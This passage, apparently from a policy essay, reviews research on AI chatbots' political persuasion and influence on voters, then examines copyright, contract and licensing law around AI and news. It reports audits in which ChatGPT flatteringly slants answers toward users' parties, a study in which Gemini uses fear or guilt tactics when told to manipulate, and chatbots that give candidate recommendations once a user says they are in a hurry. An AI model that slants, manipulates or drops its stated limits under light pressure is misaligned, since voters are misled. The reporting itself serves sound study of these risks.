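People also spent more time with the chatbots than with the videos. In a typical conversation the chatbot wrote about 600 words, several times what a person can say in a one-minute video. The comparison doesn't give the effect per minute of attention, which a campaign would want to know when deciding how to spend its money.

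Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least, but on immigration their effects differed only slightly, at 22.4 and 18.8 points. Chen and colleagues also found that no chatbot in the first experiment refused to persuade. These results suggest that who writes a model's instructions matters more than which company trained it. An instruction to persuade with information cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 points to 12.7, but slightly increased the effects of the other three models in that experiment.

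*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* provides the strongest comparison with people, because it compares AI systems with champion debaters and professional political canvassers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports an AI advantage of about 5 points across nearly 20,000 conversations.

### From opinions to actions

Elections depend on what people do, but few of these experiments measured behaviour. For *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 UK adults and assigned each to one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A model talked with participants for about seven minutes and tried to get them to sign, while those in the control group talked with an AI about something neutral. To count as having signed, a participant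 had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. In the first study, people who had the persuasive conversation also gave the organisation about 8p more of a cash bonus.

The researchers checked whether the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. They found no correlation (r was 0.05 in one study and 0.18 in the other, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). The instruction to pack the conversation with information was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Opinions moved mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among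 people who already had.

A legal test based only on changed beliefs could therefore miss an important kind of influence. An assistant that reminded one party's supporters to vote, but not the other's, might alter an election result without changing anyone's opinion. But signing a petition takes little effort, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't claim that the effect would carry over to actions that take more.

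### What weakens the effect

People resist persuasion more when they think an AI system is biased against their party. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control brings the benefits its supporters promise or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued against that view in three rounds of conversation. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the other party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians.

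The message accusing ChatGPT of bias cut its persuasive effect by 28 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 16 to 40. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 22.1 per cent with the message, compared with 34.4 per cent without it. People who saw the message wrote more and argued more, so they hadn't simply stopped listening. ChatGPT was arguing for the expert consensus, so the accusation helped people keep mistaken beliefs. A politician who calls an assistant biased may weaken its influence whether or not the charge is true.

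A more general warning, tested in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), worked better. The researchers told some participants that language models can have motives other than accuracy and may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this warning reduced the change in opinion by 48.1 per cent. Also telling people which side the model would argue for had no detectable additional effect. The warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI, which matters because putting people off useful answers would be a serious drawback.

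Two other studies found that disclosure did not reduce AI's influence on people's views. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written policy arguments. The arguments shifted their views by nearly 10 percentage points, whether the label named an AI system or a human expert as the author. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports on about 2,500 people who used a biased AI assistant to write about issues such as the death penalty. Their views shifted in the direction of the assistant's bias, and warnings before or after the task made no difference.

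These results may be compatible. A label that says "AI wrote this" doesn't give readers a reason to suspect a motive, but Orchinik and Rand's warning does. The writing task is harder to explain, because its participants were told that the assistant was biased. Perhaps people defend sentences they have put their own name to, but nobody has directly compared the two situations. For lawmakers considering mandatory warnings, the evidence so far is that warnings worked in conversations with an AI that was openly trying to persuade, but failed when the AI was helping someone write.

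### Persuasion without a captive audience

Most of these experiments paid people to listen to an argument. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to what a provider could do in secret. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

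Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

This is the most important result about providers, because it suggests that the laboratory figures are about ten times too large for a hidden slant. Part of the reason may be that people seldom raise economic policy with a chatbot, so the covert version had few chances to argue. A regulator doesn't need to know how much of the gap this explains, since a real provider would have just as few chances. But the experiment covered only one policy and one custom-built chatbot. A slant on subjects that people raise every day, such as health or rent, might have more chances to work.

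One percentage point could still decide a very close election, but only if enough voters used the same assistant and based their votes on the policy it argued about, which is a lot to assume.

Campaigns also struggle to get voters' attention. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a Democratic firm, Vector Political, sent over 3 million text messages in the 2026 campaign, which led to about 35,000 conversations with voters, or 1.2 per cent of messages. Even if every conversation had shifted the voter by 3.9 points, the average shift per message would be less than 0.05 points.

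Tadepalli concludes that the persuasion seen in studies has not carried over to the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also doubts that AI's ability to persuade will translate easily into influence. The lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring, because hardly anyone has been in a position to look for it. A provider also starts with an advantage over a campaign, because people already open its assistant several times a day and don't think of it as a canvasser.

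### How many people ask AI about politics

Estimates of political use of chatbots vary by a factor of five. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) surveyed 5,273 adults in mid-October and found that 8 per cent were using chatbots to get information about the election. Most of these users wanted to know where candidates stood or whether something they had heard was accurate. Forty per cent of these users, or about 3 per cent of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to vote.

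Other surveys with broader questions produced higher figures. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) cite 40 per cent from another survey of US adults. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56 per cent of adults said they never used chatbots to get information about politics, so up to 44 per cent do so at least occasionally. That figure would include someone who once asked ChatGPT to explain tariffs, whereas Pew's probably would not. In *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, Caucus AI expected 15 per cent of voters to seek information from chatbots.

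All of these figures leave out people who never meant to consult an AI system. The Princeton researchers note that 65 per cent of Americans report seeing AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. Records of use, however, suggest that conversations about elections are a small share of a large total. Anthropic examined 250,000 conversations with Claude in October 2026 and found that 0.51 per cent concerned elections or voting.

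### What ChatGPT told voters in their own accounts

Most audits of political answers send questions through an API, so they leave out the assistant's memory of the user. Princeton CITP instead recruited 160 ChatGPT users between 31 October and 3 November 2026 in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent ChatGPT the same political questions from each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies rated every answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

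The researchers had to ask twice under each setting to measure how much ChatGPT's answers vary anyway. After they subtracted this variation, the difference that memory made was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. They were at least a point closer to that party 19 per cent of the time, and at least a point further away 14 per cent of the time. For Republicans alone, the shift was too small to be statistically clear.

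Turning memory on did not change the political lean of the sources ChatGPT cited or its tone towards the candidates. The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised, which counting links, as IPPR did, would not have detected.

This is closer to flattery than to propaganda. If the answers move Democrats slightly left and Republicans slightly right, the parties move further apart but the average voter's position doesn't change. The researchers compared each user's answers with one another, so any political leaning in the AI judges cancels out if it is constant. Such a leaning would still distort an estimate of whether ChatGPT as a whole favours one party.

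Princeton CITP repeated the audit with 167 users a week after the vote. Before the election, ChatGPT had named a preferred candidate in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Afterwards, when asked whom the user should have voted for, it named one in 34 of 616 answers. Most of those 34 answers favoured Democrats, and memory made no difference. The share of voting-advice answers citing Democracy Works, a non-profit whose official voting information OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, fell from 78 per cent before the vote to zero a week after it.

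The researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT became more willing to choose because the election had ended or because the questions were in the past tense. They describe both sets of results as preliminary. Still, the audits detected a large change in ChatGPT's sources within days, which an annual inspection would probably have missed.

### Asking a chatbot whom to vote for

A Yale study gives a very different picture of voting advice. According to *دراسة أميركية*, an article in the Arabic-language newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, the researchers recruited about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least weekly and lived in 35 states with Senate races. In October 2026 the participants talked about the election with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini in whatever way they liked, and 36 per cent asked for help choosing a candidate.

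When users asked which candidate to choose without describing their views, Grok recommended one in 14 per cent of conversations, and the other three rarely or never did. Once users had shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 per cent of conversations and Claude in 40 per cent, with the other two in between.

ChatGPT's 79 per cent is hard to reconcile with the 2 answers in 576 that Princeton found at almost the same time. The most likely explanation is that Princeton sent single questions that mentioned one priority, such as the cost of living, while the Yale participants had whole conversations in which the chatbot could ask about their opinions. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* supports this explanation. NPR reporters posed as voters with different politics, and all five chatbots they tried refused at first to recommend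 anyone. After two or three messages, including one in which the reporter claimed to be in a hurry, all but Gemini produced a list.

A provider could truthfully tell a regulator that its assistant declines to endorse candidates when someone asks it once, so testing a promise not to endorse candidates requires several turns of conversation. The Yale researchers didn't measure whether the recommendations were accurate or slanted, or whether anyone followed them, and their sample of weekly chatbot users doesn't represent the electorate.

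### Wrong answers about how to vote

Some influence does not require persuasion. If an assistant gives someone a registration deadline that is a week too late, she may be unable to vote even though her opinions have not changed.

NPR reports on an audit in which the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. In October 2026, 13.9 per cent of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could have caused a voter to miss a deadline or a required step. Claude was wrong or out of date on one voting question in three, Microsoft's Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Anthropic objected that some of the testing used an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The auditors replied that they had compared the API with the web version and got similar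 results.

Other audits have found widely different error rates. According to CyberScoop, the non-profit States United found factual errors in 6.9 per cent of Google's AI answers and 8.2 per cent of ChatGPT's in 2025, but none when it repeated the tests in three states in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36 per cent of election answers contained at least one factual error.

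The auditors tested different products with different questions in different months, and they probably also counted errors differently. As States United's *AI and Elections* explains, American voting rules vary across states and thousands of local jurisdictions, so asking about different places could by itself change the error rate. A court or regulator can learn little from an error rate without seeing the questions used to measure it.

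Error rates also need to be compared with those of what people would otherwise have read. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* summarises a British study that made this comparison. In the study, talking to an AI system about political issues increased people's belief in true statements and reduced their belief in false ones as much as searching the web did. The typical answer may therefore help voters somewhat, even if an error such as a wrong deadline seriously harms a particular voter.

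### Telling acceptable influence from harmful influence

If an assistant explains how a tax works and a user changes her mind about the tax as a result, the assistant has influenced her. Few people would want the law to prevent that, so a legal standard needs some way to distinguish such influence from manipulation.

One approach is to count how often a model uses manipulative tactics. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* reports that Google DeepMind tried this with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. When the researchers told the Gemini 3 Pro model to manipulate, it used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3 per cent of its responses. When they gave it a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone, the figure fell to 8.8 per cent, yet some participants' beliefs still moved measurably. How often the model tried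 to manipulate didn't reliably predict how well it succeeded, so counting these tactics is a poor way to estimate effects, though it may be a fair way to judge conduct.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging influence by the views people end up with, using deliberative polls as the standard. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a representative sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Supporters think the resulting changes show roughly what the public would believe if it had time to consider the matter. This standard is attractive to a regulator because people who disagree about climate policy might still agree that deliberation is a fair way to think about it.

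The benchmark works in three steps:

1. Take a set of proposals for which a deliberative poll has already recorded the average change in opinion. Hewitt and colleagues used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting rules and AI chatbots.
2. Have other people discuss the same proposals with an AI system, and record the average change for each proposal.
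3. Check whether the proposals that gained support in the polls also gained it after the AI conversations.

The researchers ran this with 4,088 Americans and six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. They told the models to act as discussion partners and did not ask them to persuade. A quarter of the participants talked about travel instead. Among those who discussed the proposals, individual views moved by around one point on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average changes tended to go the same way as in the polls (p = 0.02 for the political questions and 0.01 for those about chatbots). The researchers found no such pattern in the travel group and no significant overall difference between the six models.

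Deliberation in the polls had brought people closer together, narrowing the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but the AI conversations left that gap essentially unchanged (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that flattery may be responsible, because a chatbot contradicts people less than a roomful of strangers would. They haven't tested this, but it would fit the slant towards the user's own party that the Princeton audits found.

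The benchmark has serious limits as a legal test. It needs a recent deliberative poll on the question at issue, and the researchers had to leave out immigration because the facts had changed too much since the last one. Somebody also chooses the experts and writes the briefing materials, so the benchmark may itself be slanted. Because it compares only people's final views, it can't show why an assistant moved them away from the poll's result, which might happen because the assistant gave them information the participants lacked. An assistant might also mislead people into views closer to the poll's result, and the benchmark wouldn't detect it.

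Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large divergences one by one, especially where the change in opinion would benefit the company that made the model. They advise against training models to score well on the benchmark. Regulators could use the benchmark in the same way, to decide what to investigate, but fining a company on the score alone would be a mistake.

### How far could a whole public move?

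The experiments and surveys together allow a rough estimate of the average effect on a population. Multiply the share of adults who use AI for election information by the effect of a persuasive conversation and by the fraction of the effect that lasts. With Pew's 8 per cent, the 3.9 points from the American experiment and a third of the effect left after a month, this gives

0.08 × 3.9 × 1/3 ≈ 0.1 point on a 100-point scale.

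With 40 per cent use, the result is

0.40 × 3.9 × 1/3 ≈ 0.5 point.

Both figures are for an extreme case in which every one of these users meets a determined persuader and all the persuaders push the same way. Neither is a percentage of votes, because a person can move several points toward a candidate and still vote for the other one. Replacing only the 3.9 with other measured effects changes the results considerably.

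| Effect of the persuader, in points | Average shift at 8% use | Average shift at 40% use |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 (for Harris, among likely Trump voters) | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 1.51 (for Trump, among likely Harris voters) | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 10 (Canada and Poland) | 0.27 | 1.33 |
| 0.37 (3.9 reduced in the ratio Kalla found for covert persuasion) | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The last row is probably the closest to a provider's hidden slant, since real assistants seldom spend several minutes campaigning. The first row also seems too high for three other reasons. The 3.9 points came from voters who opposed the candidate, and her existing supporters have less room to move towards her. Open campaigning would provoke accusations of bias, which reduced persuasion by more than a quarter in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. Rival assistants with different slants would offset one another.

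The estimate could also be too low, so it is an upper bound only for someone who accepts its inputs. It counts one conversation, while a person may consult an assistant hundreds of times a year. It leaves out AI summaries in search results, people who hear a chatbot's claim second-hand, and changes in who turns out to vote. The voters in the experiments had strong views about famous candidates, and people who know nothing about a candidate for the state senate may be easier to persuade. Finally, an average shift of 0.1 point across the whole country could be a shift of 2 points among one-twentieth of it and no shift among the rest.

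These numbers suggest that a provider might secretly swing a very close election but is unlikely to change the views of a whole nation. The estimate doesn't cover beliefs outside elections, where people may ask more often and have weaker opinions to begin with.

### Why nobody has measured one provider's effect

To isolate the effect of a provider's choices, a researcher would need two otherwise similar groups of people, one that got the altered answers and one that didn't. But when a company edits a system prompt, all its users normally get the new version at once, so there is no comparison group. Comparing the users of different assistants doesn't help much either, because people choose their assistant. If Grok's users were further to the right than Claude's, the reason might only be that people on the right are more likely to choose Grok.

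The effect is also hard to detect because it is small. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16/d² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. Detecting Kalla's effect of 0.034 would take nearly 14,000 people per group, and he had 3,160 across three groups. Asking people for their views beforehand greatly reduces the number needed, but few academics can pay for eight weeks of chatbot use on that scale. A provider with hundreds of millions of users could easily run such an experiment.

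Researchers have measured parts of the process by which control over AI answers could change beliefs. The New York Times showed that xAI's edits changed Grok's answers, but it could not measure how the answers affected readers. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation* describes research, led by the Oxford Internet Institute, that tried to go further. The researchers rebuilt the feature Grok uses to explain posts on X and found that it was more supportive of posts against abortion than of posts for abortion rights. By removing X's instructions one at a time, they traced the imbalance to a single line that told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Separately, they had models rewrite people's posts and found small, consistent shifts in the positions expressed. They then simulated real social networks to show how such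 shifts could spread. It is still unknown whether the opinions of actual people on X would shift in this way.

A provider could test whether a change to its model's answers affects beliefs by releasing the change to a random half of its users first and surveying both halves some weeks later. Users might reasonably object to a company experimenting on their political beliefs, although the company already changes the answers they get often, without measuring the effect.

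## Testing property and contract law against this influence

Even if a researcher proved that a provider's slant had changed what people believe, someone would still need a legal right to challenge it. Property and contract law already govern most of the dealings behind an AI answer, from the copying of news articles to the terms a user accepts. Both can lead to large payments and stop companies from using what belongs to others. But they do little about what an assistant tells the public, because the parties with enforceable rights mostly want payment or control, and the people who read the answers have few rights to enforce.

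### Who owns the material behind an answer

A newspaper usually owns the copyright in its articles, so it can stop others from copying its wording, though anyone may report the same facts. AI companies copy huge numbers of articles to train models, and American publishers and authors have sued them. The companies rely on fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. To decide whether copying is fair, judges consider what it was for, what kind of work it involved, how large a part the copier used and whether it harms the owner's sales or licensing.

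American courts have not settled whether training is fair use. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) lists the main rulings:

- In June 2025 Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but he refused to excuse copies that it had downloaded from pirate websites. Anthropic settled the claims over those copies for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, and the court gave final approval in July 2026.
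- Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria sided with Meta against thirteen authors, who had offered no meaningful evidence that its AI would flood the market for their books. He added that such copying will often be illegal.
- In September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled against ROSS Intelligence. This start-up had trained a legal search tool on 2,243 summaries of points of law from Westlaw, a research service that Thomson Reuters owns.

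The ROSS ruling could help publishers. According to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the court found that ROSS had harmed a fast-growing market for licensing the summaries as training data. If other courts follow this reasoning, every licence a news publisher sells will help show that unlicensed copying costs publishers money. But the court distinguished generative AI from ROSS's tool, which could only find existing passages and not write new text.

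The biggest case about news is still open. It combines twelve lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including one by the New York Times, with 10.8 million works at stake, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. In September, OpenAI asked the court to rule that its training was fair use, and the US government supports it, as Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports. On 4 December, the Second Circuit appeals court revived two media companies' claims that OpenAI had stripped their articles of copyright management information, such as the author's name (Weld (2026), in *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*). Those claims concern what OpenAI did to the articles before training on them, so winning would not necessarily make ChatGPT name authors in its answers.

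A publisher that wins a copyright case gets money or an order that stops the copying. Neither remedy requires the provider to inform its users better. Anthropic's settlement covers only its past conduct, not its models' outputs. An order that kept the Times out of ChatGPT altogether would give users one fewer newspaper to draw on there.

Strong copyright could also leave fewer providers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has asked the New York court to avoid a sweeping ruling for either side. Its *Why Wikimedia Is Speaking Up in a Major AI Copyright Case* (2026) argues that if training is not fair use, only the largest companies will be able to pay for the content, and that if AI companies get a blanket right to ignore licences, publishers will restrict access to more of their work. The concern about cost is reasonable, since Digiday's *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with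 Meta* cites a report that Meta agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year, about ten times what DeepSeek said it spent on training its model.

### McCabe on learning that nobody owns

Copyright in the articles does not settle who owns what a model learned from them. A model stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. McCabe, who spent twenty years negotiating technology contracts at companies including IBM and Accenture, argues in *Shadow Derivatives* (2026) that no category of American intellectual property fits what models learn, and that companies have gained exclusive control of it anyway.

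McCabe's argument starts from *Baker v. Selden*, an 1879 case in which the Supreme Court held that copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system did not cover the system itself. Congress later wrote this limit into the copyright statute, which excludes systems, processes and methods of operation. McCabe thinks the limit also excludes model weights, because they make a model work and nobody reads them as expression. Patents suit separate inventions better than learning that builds up through use. Trade secret law may cover weights, but it allows rivals to discover the same thing independently or reverse-engineer it from the product.

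AI companies fill the gap with standard contracts. McCabe describes five kinds of clause that work together:

- The customer buys a service, so using the system gives it no share in the system.
- The customer owns the "output", which means only the text or images returned for a prompt.
- The provider keeps every right that the contract doesn't expressly grant.
- Improvements belong to the provider, whoever's feedback led to them.
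- The customer may not reverse-engineer the model or use its output to train a competing one.

McCabe calls the resulting assets "contractual derivatives". In his example, a bank licenses a fraud-detection system that improves as it trains on the bank's transactions and corrections. The contract gives every improvement to the seller. When the contract ends, the seller offers the improved system to the bank's competitors.

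McCabe accepts that the banks' agreement to the terms carries weight because they have lawyers, but he doubts that they knew what they were giving up. A bank can't see what the model learned from its data, the value of that learning emerges later, and negotiators usually focus on price and service levels. American appeals courts disagree about how far contracts can restrict uses that copyright law allows. One upheld a contract limiting the use of a database that copyright did not protect, because a contract binds only its parties. Another refused to enforce terms that gave copyright-like protection to the functional parts of software.

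McCabe proposes three questions for judges. Does the contract give one side exclusive control over learning that intellectual property law leaves unprotected? Could the customer see and value what it was giving away when it agreed? Would enforcing the contract undermine copyright's exclusion of systems and processes? Depending on the answers, a court might enforce the contract, read it narrowly or refuse to enforce particular restrictions.

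McCabe's claim that providers learn from every customer is doubtful for the largest AI companies. In *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, Dinneen and Vagle (2026) quote OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises, in their business terms, not to train on customers' content, but consider the promises too vague. If Goldstein and Salib are right that user data now matters little, the clause that gives improvements to the provider also matters less than McCabe thinks.

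The ban on using a model's output to train rivals matters more here because it protects existing assistants from new ones. If courts refused to enforce it, more companies might enter the market, and any one provider's slant would then have less influence. That indirect effect is the most McCabe's proposal could do about influence over belief, since his questions concern who may reuse what a model has learned. Under the output clause, the woman in Leeds may well own the answer she got about disability benefits. She can copy or publish it, but owning it doesn't entitle her to a better answer.

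### Who can enforce a contract

In *Private Law in Unregulated Spaces*, Rowe (2024) argues that contracts over data can give stronger control than ordinary property rights. A landowner must obey planning rules and other public limits, while a company that controls data by contract faces few such limits. The same contracts usually disclaim liability, so the provider can keep control of the system while accepting little responsibility for any harm it causes.

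To sue over a slanted answer, a user would need a promise that the provider broke, and she would have to find out about the breach. Dinneen and Vagle show how hard this is even for businesses. Only the AI company knows what data it trains on, so a customer can hardly detect a breach unless an employee reveals it. Providers can also usually change the terms without the customer's agreement. Anthropic does not offer its Fable 5 model to organisations that insist that it retain none of their data. It says that it keeps the data for safety work and doesn't train on it, but customers who want the best model have to accept this condition. Individual users have much less bargaining power than these organisations.

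Many of the people affected have no contract with the provider. If an assistant's slant decides a local election, the result also affects residents who have never used the assistant. Courts sometimes let outsiders enforce a contract that the parties meant to benefit them, but a chatbot's terms of service are unlikely to name the electorate. Cloud contracts would not help these residents either. The published terms between Microsoft and OpenAI cover hosting, licences and revenue, so even Microsoft could not use them to correct a slant.

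Damages are also a poor remedy for this kind of harm. In contract, they normally put the claimant where she would have been if the contract had been performed, and she has to show that the breach probably caused her loss. If a slant changes the mind of one user in 200, each user can show only a 0.5 per cent chance that it changed hers, and a civil court normally requires more than 50 per cent. Even if she could prove causation, a court would struggle to put a price on having held a mistaken view of a tax for six months.

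A class action could solve part of this problem. If a provider promised ten million subscribers neutral answers and broke that promise, refunding each of them $20 would cost it $200 million. But the provider writes the terms and has little reason to make such a promise, and many users pay nothing, so a court would have no payment to refund.

### How companies "buy" or "ask" for data

Contracts also determine what providers get from the public. Solow-Niederman's *AI and Doctrinal Collapse* (2026) examines what happens when copyright and privacy law cover the same data and the line between them blurs. By her account, OpenAI has argued that neither body of law restricted its use of training data because the data was public, but it has also refused to disclose the data, saying it is confidential. When the New York Times wanted OpenAI to preserve its chatbot's output as evidence, the company objected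 that this would violate its users' privacy.

She argues that American AI companies exploit the difference between copyright claims, which can lead to enormous damages and public anger, and privacy claims, which have so far cost them little. Plaintiffs raised privacy claims in two early lawsuits over scraping. One group gave up after the judge dismissed its complaint, and the other dropped its privacy claims and kept a single copyright claim.

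Companies therefore "buy" data from another business or "ask" users for it through privacy policies and terms of service. Both methods reduce the copyright risk and take advantage of weak privacy law. Reddit, for example, has licensed its users' posts to Google and OpenAI. A teenager who posted about a new diagnosis in a chronic illness forum agreed to Reddit's terms, but she probably didn't expect her post to train an AI model. Solow-Niederman points out that the deal involves only the two companies, so nobody has to consider what the teenager wanted.

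The "ask" is often a default setting. A 2025 study she cites found that all six American chatbot developers it examined trained on users' conversations by default. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered a partial opt-out, while Meta offered most American users none. In the European Union, a company needs a lawful basis for each stage of processing personal data, which makes the method harder to use there.

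Users occasionally force a company to change its terms. SoundCloud, a music-sharing site, did so in 2025 after musicians protested that it might train AI on their work. But Solow-Niederman thinks that buying licences and asking users for data both favour established companies, because a start-up can't afford many licences and has few users. Meta, with more than three billion users, can get data by rewriting a privacy policy. Even Nvidia is less well placed, because it mainly sells chips to other businesses.

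Better consent rules would give the teenager more control over her post, but they would not help the patients who later ask an assistant about the same illness and get an answer that her post helped to shape.

### Which publishers get into the answers

Private licences affect what assistants tell people more directly when they cover grounding, which lets AI systems consult articles when a user asks a question. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that Rob Kelly, who tracks such deals, had logged 99 by September and sees training becoming a smaller part of them. Digiday likewise finds that the deals' value to news companies now lies mainly in grounding.

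Meta signed seven publishers in December 2025, including CNN, Fox News and USA Today, and Digiday understands that it has since added Condé Nast. In July 2026 Microsoft agreed to pay the Australian company Nine an undisclosed sum to show summaries of its newspapers' articles in Copilot (AdNews' *Nine closes AI content deal with Microsoft* (2026)). Apple has signed about twenty publishers for Siri, including the Guardian and the BBC. According to Inc. Russia, Apple has not disclosed the terms, but people familiar with them say it will pay from a common fund based on how often Siri uses each publisher's work. Lawsuits can also lead to licences, as when the Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its case against OpenAI with a commercial deal (Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026)).

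These contracts could change the answer the woman in Leeds gets. In IPPR's test, ChatGPT never used the BBC as a source, but Siri now has permission to. She had no part in either arrangement and can't read the terms.

Some evidence suggests that a licence also brings prominence. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Plays Favorites With 20+ Publishers* describes work by David Konitzny of Peec AI, who examined the settings of ChatGPT's news search. He found that licensed publishers' articles arrived as ready-made summaries, while other websites supplied fragments of text. In his sample of 1,000 cases, the licensed summaries filled 70 per cent of the top three places and 23 per cent of places seven to ten. However, the licensed publishers are mostly large ones that might have done well anyway, as the Guardian did on Gemini. OpenAI has not commented.

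A licence doesn't guarantee attention either. The same article reports that, in one count of ChatGPT's citations, Vogue had more than 31,000 and The Atlantic, which also has a deal, had 724. Those figures suggest that ChatGPT's users often ask about things to buy, and that signing more publishers won't necessarily put more political journalism in front of them.

Small publishers still rarely get a deal, although Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) reports that more than a dozen intermediaries now help publishers control or charge for AI companies' access. Licensed publishers used to get more visits from AI systems than unlicensed ones, but that advantage had almost vanished by the end of 2025. Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive, told the Reuters Institute at Oxford that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the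 largest publisher. If he is right, a single contract could tilt what ChatGPT tells a whole country about its own politics without anyone breaching a contract or infringing a copyright.

### The case for general-purpose law

Gregory Dickinson, an American law professor, thinks these gaps are a poor reason for new statutes. He argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that old rules about harm, fraud and contract adapt to new technology better than rules legislators write for it. Legislators can't predict how a technology will develop, and the companies with the most at stake are the best organised to influence legislators. Agencies then find their own rules slow and risky to update.

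Special rules can also strengthen the companies they target. Mississippi required social networks to verify their users' ages, and Bluesky, a small rival to X, stopped operating in the state because complying would have cost too much. A costly duty to check AI answers could likewise leave people with fewer assistants to choose from, giving the remaining companies more influence.

Dickinson shows how existing law can apply to AI systems. Defamation has never required a human author. A phone company once faced liability for printing a garage's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear". An AI company could be liable if a defective design produced a false and damaging statement about someone, or if the company kept publishing the statement after learning of it. Courts can sometimes presume carelessness from an accident itself when nobody can identify the fault in the machine. A judge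 let a case over Toyota cars that accelerated without warning proceed even though the plaintiff's expert couldn't name the software bug responsible. Consumer law already forbids deceptive business practices, whatever technology a business uses.

Consumer law is probably the strongest part of this case. If a company advertised its assistant as neutral while secretly instructing it to favour one party, a consumer protection agency could act without waiting for a new statute or proving that any particular user had changed her mind. McCabe's three questions would also let judges control AI contracts with existing doctrines.

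But a slanted answer may contain no false statement about anyone. It can consist entirely of true facts, and an omission is not a statement. Dickinson accepts that an injured person has no claim unless somebody wronged her. He suggests insurance for losses that are nobody's fault, but this would be hard to arrange for a mistaken belief. Case law also develops only when people sue, and the woman in Leeds, unlike someone hurt by a self-driving car, has no reason to suspect that anything went wrong.

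### Bargaining together

A small publisher can't do much alone against OpenAI or Google, but publishers are beginning to negotiate as groups. SPUR, whose founders include the BBC, the Financial Times and the Guardian, is the loosest of these groups. It sets shared standards for how AI companies use and pay for news but leaves members free to make their own deals. In October 2026 it gained more than 40 members, including the New York Times (Stanciuc (2026), in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*).

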